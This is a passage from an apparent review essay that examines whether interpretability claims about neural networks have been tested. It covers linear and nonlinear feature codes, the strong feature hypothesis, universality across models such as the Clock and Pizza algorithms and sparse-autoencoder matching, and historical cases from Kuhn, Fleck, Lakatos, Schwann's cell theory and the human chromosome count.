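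Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether the circle does the arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B and found that it does not. To work out what month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, it tended to answer "14" or, oddly, "114". When the model got a month question wrong, it had often computed the right sum and failed only at the conversion.

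So the original intervention worked because the model uses the circle to identify the starting month, and the result shows less about how the model adds. But the adding mechanism also has circles, which represent a sum by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10, much as the last digit of a number repeats every ten steps. Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving activations around these circles, although they had to make the change ten times its natural size.

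In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. They found that the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. If the counts lay along a straight line instead, 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart unless that line were very long. On a winding curve, nearby counts can point in noticeably different directions.

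The claim that every feature is a single direction has been tested and has failed. The weekday circle alone would be inconclusive, but the cycles used in addition and the character count make the claim hard to defend unless each point on a curve counts as a separate feature. None of these cases contradicts Olah's broader version of the claim, because each curve fits in a flat subspace of a few dimensions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), as of August 2025 there was no known pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects behaviour had a nonlinear code.

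### Codes that depend on size

Some smaller networks do use a non-linear code. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and store all their memory in a single vector. The researchers expected the networks to keep each position in its own linear subspace.

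To check, they looked for subspaces they could swap between two sequences to make the network repeat a mixture of both. This worked in large networks but not in small ones, even though the small ones could do the task. The small networks' memory turned out to be layered like an onion, with each token stored in the same direction wherever it appeared, at a magnitude set by its position.

Suppose each copy is a tenth the size of the previous one. The network would store "cab" as *c* + 0.1*a* + 0.01*b*. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the letter with the largest copy, *c*, then removes it, which leaves *a* as the largest. A linear probe could measure how much *c* the vector contains, but not directly where *c* was in the sequence. Working that out is like reading the digits of a number, so a total of 1.01 would mean that *c* came first and third.

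Csordás and colleagues then tried to change one token by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for its position.

| Size of the network's memory | Success when swapping linear subspaces | Success when changing a token at its scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The second method also works on large networks that have linear subspaces, so its success there does not mean that they use an onion code. But in the smallest networks, it works even though the search for linear subspaces fails almost completely. The networks with 128 units are an intermediate case, since subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 54% of the time.

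The claim that neural networks keep all their features in linear subspaces has therefore been tested and found false. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. An onion code suits a memory that the network empties in order, but it would be awkward for looking up one item in the middle. Csordás and colleagues think the pressure to compress many features into a small residual stream could produce something similar in large models, but they did not look for it there.

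### Sums that keep track of order

The onion code is still a sum of vectors, so a network can represent concepts additively even when a linear probe cannot read them. In the simplest version of the additive claim, a network would represent "2, 1, 7" as the sum of one vector for each number, but then it could not distinguish that sequence from "2, 7, 1".

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose to solve this with Smolensky's tensor products, which combine each item's vector (the "filler") with the vector for its position (the "role"). They add a linear transformation, *W*, and a constant, *b*:

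*h* = *W*(*f*₂ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₂ + *f*₇ ⊗ *r*₃) + *b*

The main experiment with sequences used 20 possible numbers and six positions. Treating each pairing of number and position as a separate feature would require 120 vectors, while this scheme needs only 26 and the shared matrix *W*. For sentences, the roles can be subject, verb and object.

Zhang and McCoy fitted the equation to several kinds of network. In recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, the equation explained about 94% of the variance. When they replaced the real vector with the fitted one, the rest of the network produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef", the equation explained more than 90% of the variance in models built to produce sentence embeddings, and more than 60% in three language models.

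The proposal accounts for other findings. If two sequences differ only in their second number, subtracting their vectors cancels everything else and leaves the difference between two fillers in the second role. Any other pair with the same substitution leaves the same difference, which is why analogies like the one with "king" and "queen" work. A linear probe in effect undoes the product for one role, which works under Smolensky's condition that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The onion code also fits the equation, but its roles differ in little except size. This breaks Smolensky's condition, so the probe fails.

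A good fit does not show that networks build their vectors from separate fillers and roles. An additive model with a free vector for each of the 120 combinations includes every solution of the filler-role equation, so it would fit the training data at least as well. A stronger test would fit the equation without some combinations, such as "chef" as an object, and check whether it predicts their vectors. Zhang and McCoy also chose the roles by hand and used sentences with one fixed structure.

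The additive claim has held when tested in controlled settings, such as with these sequences and sentences or with the invented words of Arora and colleagues. For ordinary text inside a language model, the main support comes from sparse autoencoders, which can describe activations only as sums.

### Why training might produce directions

Fewer direct tests might be enough if theory gave a good reason to expect linear codes, and the equation for next-token probabilities provides part of one. The log-odds of two tokens are a linear function of the context vector, so a model that predicts well must arrange its context vectors so that linear measurements give the right odds. If gender shifts the odds of "king" against "queen" and of "uncle" against "aunt" in the same way, a single direction can account for the shift in both pairs.

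Yibo Jiang and colleagues developed this idea in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024). They assumed that text depends on hidden two-valued concepts, and showed that next-token training, combined with the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find, favours linear codes for those concepts. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, models that assign the same probabilities to text either all have a given linear property or all lack it. Linearity of this kind would then depend on what a model has learned to predict rather than on chance differences between training runs.

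These results apply most directly to the model's last step, where the design already makes the odds linear. They give less reason to expect linear codes in the middle layers, where later nonlinear steps can still transform the activations. Similar reasoning predicts some of the exceptions. Karkada and colleagues (2026) traced circular arrangements to symmetries in the statistics of language, much as Prieto and colleagues derived a circle of months from word counts. The theory therefore makes it more plausible that features lie in linear subspaces, but not that each feature has only one dimension.

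### The strong feature hypothesis

A separate question is whether a list of a network's features would explain everything it does. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 against what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, everything a network represents has its own direction, and each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If this were true, researchers could in principle list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones. Smith doubted that many researchers would defend the hypothesis if asked, but thought that plans for such lists depended on it.

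One of Smith's objections concerns the intermediate steps of a computation. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, and a network might have a direction that works like one. The direction's meaning would depend on its role in the computation. Since it would refer to nothing in the text, nobody could work out that meaning from the texts that activate it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a deeper objection by distinguishing explicit from tacit representation. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched thousands of continuations and the first move did better on average. The preference is real, and the program's final choice is stored somewhere, but no part of the program needs to represent the reason. Explicit representation also cannot account for all of a system's knowledge. If the program had to look up a stored rule to move a knight, it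 would also need to be able to apply that rule, so at some point it must behave correctly without looking up a rule.

One reader of the argument suggested in reply that networks have good reason to use directions wherever a later layer has to make a decision about a concept and combine it with others. Smith accepted that such arguments exist but considered the question empirical. Another reader pointed out that current methods cannot show whether the strong hypothesis is false or whether it is true but its features are unintelligible to people. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that did not break down into directions would count against the strong hypothesis. Smith also saw the work of Engels and colleagues as evidence against the one-dimensional version.

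A third reader asked whether the blocks of neurons in a transformer weren't an obvious example of such a structure, since they apply a nonlinear function. Smith agreed that this was the most natural reading. Smith thought the toy models had led researchers to hope that anything directions could not explain would behave like noise. The exchange shows that the hypothesis is hard to test while "feature" has no fixed definition, because a defender can widen the term to cover each new exception. Researchers have inherited the most distinctive part of the hypothesis, that a network explicitly represents everything it knows, without testing it.

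### What happens without the linear restriction

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why methods that can find any kind of code do not solve the problem raised by these exceptions. The paper examines causal abstraction, the kind of test Méloux and colleagues used to match two algorithms to one small network. To find where a network stores an algorithm's variables, researchers train an "alignment map" that translates activations into those variables. They then change a variable and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations.

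Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map between a network and an algorithm is unrestricted, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, and that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every output. It also assumes that the network solves the task and has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

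If a layer still contains the whole input, a powerful enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and produce activations that lead to the required output. The match is then not evidence of how the network works, because the map has carried out the algorithm.

Experiments showed that training can find such maps even when the network cannot do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, says that one of them gave something to the other, and stops before the recipient's name. Two Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned to complete the sentence. Yet nonlinear maps perfectly matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, even when those models were randomly initialised. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model with 410 million parameters that had learned the task.

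Restricting the map is therefore useful, because it lets the test fail when the network cannot do the task. But this doesn't show that features are linear. Limiting the number of layers in a nonlinear map would also exclude some spurious matches, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The choice of map also affects the findings. On a task that compares pairs of inputs, certain variables seemed to have become much harder to find by the third layer when the maps were linear, but could be found in every layer with nonlinear maps.

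*Parasite Features* (2026) argues that even linear maps can create false matches. Suppose one neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but nothing later in the model reads it. Another direction records whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model uses it to choose the verb. An alignment map can pick a direction halfway between the two. Suppose researchers then replace the value along this direction with its value from a sentence that differs only in the subject's gender. This also shifts the activations along the singular–plural direction, by half as much as the gender neuron's value differs between the two sentences. The verb may then change, as if gender controlled it.

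The broader claim that large language models keep all their features in linear subspaces is supported only by methods that presuppose it. Linear methods can miss exceptions, so the absence of known exceptions is weak evidence. Unrestricted methods don't settle the question either, because they find matches even in networks that cannot do the task. A better test would fix the complexity of a nonlinear map in advance and require the map to predict the effects of interventions unlike those used to train it. The map would also have to fail on a randomised copy of the model.

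## Has universality been tested?

Researchers can test superposition and linearity in a single network, but testing universality requires comparing at least two. The result depends on what they compare, because two networks might share any one of individual neurons, feature directions, the overall arrangement of their representations, or whole algorithms without sharing the others.

| What networks might share | How researchers compare it | What the comparison can miss |
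|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | Correlate the activations of every neuron in one network with those in the other, on the same inputs | A feature that has its own neuron in one network but is spread over several in the other |
| Feature directions | Train a sparse autoencoder on each network and match the latents | Features that the autoencoders overlooked or divided up differently |
| Overall geometry | Compute a similarity index, for example by checking whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close in the other | Different computations on the same arrangement |
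| Algorithms | Reverse engineer each network and compare the explanations | Anything the explanations leave out |

The result also depends on how different the networks are. They may differ in size, design, training data or only in their random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assumed that changing the starting weights, or "seed", is the smallest of these changes. Networks that don't match after a change of seed are unlikely to match after a bigger change.

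### Neurons that recur

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different seeds, conditions they chose to favour agreement. They ran 100 million tokens through the models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with it, and averaged these correlations. Some correlation is inevitable with tens of thousands of candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models to get a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its average exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 would qualify.

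In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, qualified as universal. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2. The 2015 matching experiment had found many more counterparts in the early layers of image networks, but its count used raw correlations above 0.5, with no baseline subtracted.

The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints, and that switching them off makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

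The claim that separately trained language models have mostly the same neurons has therefore been tested and failed, although a small and apparently important minority of neurons does recur. The models could still have the same features but divide them among neurons differently. The result is also consistent with Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one network even if it has no counterpart in another.

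### Matching dictionaries

Researchers compare autoencoder dictionaries to look for shared features that do not line up with neurons. They first need to know how well two dictionaries of the same network agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. An algorithm paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

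Two autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30%. The unmatched latents were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10.

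These percentages depend on the autoencoder. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries, and autoencoders with the older ReLU design agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Agreement can also arise trivially when autoencoders share a seed. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the public collection the team used had started from the same seed.

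The mismatch may be less serious than the percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they tend to occupy the same subspaces with every seed.

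Two autoencoders can span the same space even if none of their latents match. Suppose one describes a four-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and another uses (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the whole space, but every direction in the first has a similarity of ½ or −½ with every direction in the second, so no latents count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

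These studies look at one network at a time, so they do not test universality. Their results contradict the idea that an autoencoder recovers a network's one true list of features. They also make failed matches between different networks hard to interpret, because the autoencoders alone could cause many of those failures.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested a looser claim, that features are arranged similarly relative to one another in different models even if the features themselves differ. They paired latents from two models that were active on the same tokens, then measured whether latents with similar directions in one model had partners with similar directions in the other. This comparison ignores rotation, so the models need not share coordinates. In the middle layers, latents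 paired by activation scored much higher than latents paired at random.

The claim about relationships could have failed this test, but it held for the latents the study kept. The study kept only pairs whose most strongly activating tokens shared a keyword. It also removed latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, which raised the scores considerably. The main comparisons were between models from the same family, such as two Pythia models or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The study therefore shows that matching features also have similar neighbours, but not what share of features match.

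*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a single dictionary on four models at once. For the same input, any two models activated largely the same latents (about 24 of 32), and so did a fifth model that the dictionary was not trained on. However, adapters had already translated every model's activations into a common space, which builds in some of the agreement. So far, only methods that select or create the agreement before measuring it support the broader claim that language models share most of their features.

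### Two ways to add on a clock

Reverse engineering avoids this problem, but so far researchers have done it completely only for small networks with simple tasks. A favourite task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer placed the numbers around a circle, added the angles of the two inputs and read off the answer. This algorithm became known as the Clock.

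Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*, and attention can perform it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network with its attention fixed at a constant. This network also placed the numbers on a circle, but it seemed to take the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre towards 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, though closer to the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 10, which also add up to 4 on a clock, lies on the same line, extended past the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line, so the network only has to identify the line. Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm, after the slices around the lines.

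The two algorithms predict different scores for a candidate answer *c*, where *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Only the Pizza's score depends on how far apart the inputs are. It drops to zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle. The networks use several circles, with the numbers in different orders, which makes up for this. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. When they trained new networks with less and less constant attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock. Many networks seemed to learn neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles,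 and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

Two later papers, which share most of their authors, dispute this apparent counterexample to universality. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They then examined all the neurons that used a given circle as a group. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as they did in the Pizza network. A true Clock would have produced only the rim. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and the team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

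*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes one algorithm that covers all the earlier accounts. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few circles together leave only one.

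Some of this agreement comes from describing the networks more abstractly. Described abstractly enough, all networks that add correctly do the same thing, so a claim of universality should include a prediction that a network could violate and still add correctly. McCracken and colleagues make such a prediction, that the number of circles a network uses grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number at which the count wraps around). Their measurements confirmed this for networks that learn their own input vectors or have more than one hidden layer, but the simplest networks, which have neither feature, use every available circle.

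Later work only partly reflects the dispute. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the Clock as the algorithm the original transformer uses. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence of multiple solutions, but also mentions the proposed unification.

### Shuffling five cards

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) tested universality on a broader family of tasks. A network receives two operations, such as two ways of shuffling five cards, and must name the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and also studied 50 seeds on the five-card shuffles.

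They concluded that the networks used mathematical representations, which assign a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. The simplest one for shuffles uses a single number, 1 if the shuffle is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if it is made of an odd number. An odd shuffle followed by an even one is odd, just as −1 × 1 = −1. Knowing whether the answer is odd or even rules out half of the 120 possibilities, and larger matrices can identify the exact one.

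All the networks appeared to use this algorithm, but they learned different representations, and different numbers of them, depending on the seed. Chughtai and colleagues took the shared algorithm as evidence for weak universality and the differing representations as evidence against strong universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for shuffles in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. In their account, a neuron might check whether the first card ends up in fifth place. The first shuffle contributes a number for the place where it puts that card: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The second contributes the negative of the number for the place whose card it moves to fifth. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel and the card ends up fifth. Enough of these checks identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

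Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account too, and they could not replicate the rest. They also found that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the networks' loss, a result the matrix account did not predict. The absolute value keeps the negative sums that a ReLU discards, and those sums are some of the cases in which the numbers fail to cancel.

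Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams had noticed real patterns in the neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They combined the two accounts and tested the result by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the five-card shuffles, and all 100 were perfectly accurate. A program based on the earlier check-by-check account could not guarantee any accuracy above zero for any of them. The program based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

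Wu and colleagues also found a reason for some of the apparent arbitrariness. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned one representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues report that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rarer one.

Strong universality failed when tested on these tasks. Weak universality has been narrowed, since the best current account covers only about half of the networks trained on a single group. Two teams also could not agree on the algorithm in the same small network, which weakens any quick claim that two networks use the same algorithm.

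### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the far more ambitious Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with images and texts as the shadows. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the central evidence is that models that do better on tasks also tend to have more similar representations. This trend also appears when language models are compared with vision models.

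One way to compare such models is to give a set of photographs to the vision model and their captions to the language model. For each photograph, researchers list the ten others closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the photograph's score is 0.3. The final score is the average over all photographs.

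Larger models can score higher on similarity because they have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a 2026 correction by Gröger and colleagues, who shuffled the data so that the items no longer corresponded and measured how much similarity remained.

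After the correction, the trend largely disappeared for indices that compare the whole arrangement of the data but remained for those that compare nearest neighbours. Models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1, 3 and 4, although the gap between the pairs is 9 in the first set and 2 in the second. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, call the version limited to neighbourhoods the Aristotelian hypothesis, and explain the conflicting results by showing that the indices test different criteria.

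*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. It also found that vision and language models agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do. The hypothesis that capable models converge has been tested and narrowed to a claim about neighbourhoods.

Models' representations may converge without converging on a picture of reality. Huh and colleagues propose that models converge on a probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations could not become more and more like it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that, without a better criterion for what a representation is about, some of the measured agreement could be spurious correlation.

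### What agreement can hide

Networks can develop similar features because they share training data, without any general law. Two models trained on the same medical abstracts, for example, may both develop a neuron for medical abstracts. Gurnee and colleagues found little similarity despite using the same data, so this does not undermine their result, but it weakens the evidence for universality from studies such as those of pairs of Pythia models. Photographs and text are not fully independent either, because people write captions to describe what is in the photographs. Networks can also be similar without any training, since even those with random weights preserve some of the structure of their input. A cleaner test would train models on data with no overlap, then check whether they are more similar to each other than randomised copies are, and nearly as similar as models trained on the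 same data.

Two networks can also get a high similarity score while using different mechanisms. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by placing numbers on a circle, so an index applied at that stage would score the two networks as very similar, even though the Clock then adds angles and the Pizza takes midpoints. For similar reasons, Chughtai and colleagues doubted that such indices measure what researchers want to know.

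*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends a stricter test called model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer and check whether the combined network works. Success shows that the later layers can use the other network's representation, but not that the two networks would have processed it the same way. A powerful enough connecting layer could also account for much of the success by transforming the representation into one the later layers can use.

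### How much depends on universality?

Chughtai and colleagues argue that if universality holds, researchers can study small models closely and apply what they learn to the large ones that people use. If it doesn't, they argue, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that work on the large models directly. Researchers therefore need universality if they trace a circuit in GPT-2 to learn about a model a thousand times larger, but not if they train a sparse autoencoder on the larger model itself.

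The tests with different seeds provide little evidence about this use because they keep the size of the model fixed. Findings that recur in different models are better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on induction heads, attention components in many language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers have also found weekdays or months represented in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These cases show that some findings transfer, but not how many, because a list of recurring findings omits those that researchers found in one model and never saw again.

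Gurnee and colleagues suggest using universality more modestly, to decide what to study first. Even if most features and circuits are peculiar to one model, they argue, the ones that recur across models are probably more fundamental. This use requires only the limited agreement between models that experiments have found. Predictions such as the one in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, that insights from seven Pythia models would carry over to GPT-4, require much more agreement. Researchers have inherited, but not yet tested, the general assumption that explanations carry over from small language models to large ones.

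## How did other sciences settle on assumptions, and what exposed the wrong ones?

Scientists in other fields have also relied on assumptions for years before anyone tested them properly. Some were right, others were wrong, and a few of the wrong ones were still useful. Thomas Kuhn, Ludwik Fleck and Imre Lakatos tried to explain how scientists come to hold such assumptions and when they are right to keep them.

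### Why scientists commit themselves

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, called research within an accepted paradigm "normal science". Scientists doing normal science take the paradigm for granted and work on the puzzles it leaves open, such as measuring a known constant more precisely. They usually know roughly what result to expect. If they don't get it, their colleagues tend to blame them rather than the theory.

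An anomaly is a result that scientists had no reason to expect under their paradigm. They eventually explain most anomalies or set them aside. If every attempt to explain serious ones fails, scientists begin to doubt the paradigm itself. Kuhn called this a crisis, and it may end with a new paradigm replacing the old one.

In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963), Kuhn argued that science depends on such commitments. Students learn a paradigm before they are equipped to judge it, then use it to decide which problems are worth years of detailed work. The paradigm also gives them the precise expectations they need to recognise an anomaly. For example, an extra planet would surprise only someone who had some idea of how many there should be.

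In *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), the Polish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck studied how claims become facts. He held that people can only know things as members of a group that exchanges ideas, which he called a thought collective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, each collective develops a "thought style" that shapes what its members see. Fleck noticed that scientists present their results in journals as provisional. Handbook writers then select from these results and arrange them into a system, and most of the caution disappears. Textbooks and popular accounts make the claims simpler and more certain still. A tentative claim can become a fact in this way without anyone misrepresenting it on purpose.

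Fleck's main example was the Wassermann test for syphilis, introduced in 1906. Its inventors mixed a patient's blood serum with an extract from syphilitic organs because they thought the test detected antibodies against the microbe. Other researchers soon found that extracts from healthy organs worked too, so the original explanation was wrong. After much adjustment, the test was still good enough for doctors to use for decades. But Löwy (2016) stresses Fleck's view that thought collectives can err, sometimes with disastrous consequences.

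The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell reasonable persistence from stubbornness. In a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he described research programmes as having a "hard core" of claims that their members agree not to question. When a prediction fails, they change an auxiliary hypothesis instead. Lakatos called a programme progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the fact.

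Astronomers twice explained a planet's unexpected motion by proposing an unseen planet, and they were right only the first time. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Observers found Neptune within a degree of that position in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Vulcan was at first as reasonable a proposal as Neptune, and astronomers learned that only one of them existed by searching for both.

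### Cells that formed like crystals

Olah and colleagues modelled the three claims of "Zoom In" on three claims about cells that the German physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims but no longer accept the third, which "Zoom In" calls "horribly wrong".

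Schwann thought that new cells condensed out of a fluid, starting with the nucleus. The idea was attractive because it explained growth by ordinary physical processes, without a special life force. It also agreed with what the botanist Matthias Schleiden had reported about plants. It was hard to refute by looking at dead tissue, which may contain loose nuclei, small cells and large cells but does not show which came from which.

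Some of the evidence against the third claim was older than the claim itself. Barthélemy Dumortier and Hugo von Mohl had described dividing plant cells in the 1830s. Robert Remak followed dividing cells in animal embryos, and in 1852 he argued that animal cells come only from other cells. Rudolf Virchow made this view famous from 1855 with the slogan "every cell from a cell". The third claim therefore lasted about 15 years as a serious view. Biologists could drop it without giving up the other two, because cells can be the units of living things however they form. Even the first claim has exceptions, such as skeletal muscle fibres, which have many nuclei inside a single membrane.

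The textbook version of Schwann's claims is an example of what Fleck described. Olah and colleagues used a summary that appears in many biology texts, and noted that they could not find out who first translated or wrote it.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

At the end of the 19th century, counts of human chromosomes ranged from 16 to 38, according to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015). The chromosomes lay crowded together in thin slices of tissue, so researchers had to decide which shapes were separate chromosomes. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter counted 47 in men and 48 in women. Theophilus Painter then found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and settled on 48 for both sexes. In 1923 he acknowledged that he could find only 46 in his best cells, but at least 40 later studies still supported 48 before anyone corrected it in 1956.

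Painter finished drawing each cell before counting its chromosomes, so that the expected number, 48, would not influence the drawing. But Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, show how a researcher could still explain away a count that didn't match. When one of Painter's drawings contained 50 chromosomes, he suggested that the blade had cut some of them in two. He may have been right, since the drawing combined two slices of tissue. But if the blade had cut two of 46 chromosomes in half, he would have counted the expected 48 and had no reason to look for cuts.

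A small difference in scrutiny can have a large effect. Suppose the accepted count is 48, but a cell is so blurred that only one attempt in ten gives that number. A researcher who stops at 48 but recounts after any other result has a 65% chance of reaching 48 within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If 40 researchers work this way, most of them will honestly report having counted 48.

The purpose of the count mattered too. Martin and Lynch write that Painter campaigned for 48 as the human chromosome number partly to end speculation that the number differed between races. Once biologists had agreed on a number, it was good enough for catalogues of species, and little else depended on it. Leo Sachs wrote that "the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number" when he reaffirmed the figure of 48 in 1952.

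That year, three researchers independently discovered that a dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads their chromosomes apart. Soviet scientists had used the same treatment in 1934, but poor communication and Stalin's purge of geneticists limited its influence elsewhere. Ferguson-Smith notes that the three later researchers still failed to find the correct number of chromosomes. The count stayed wrong until someone was willing to believe what the better images showed.

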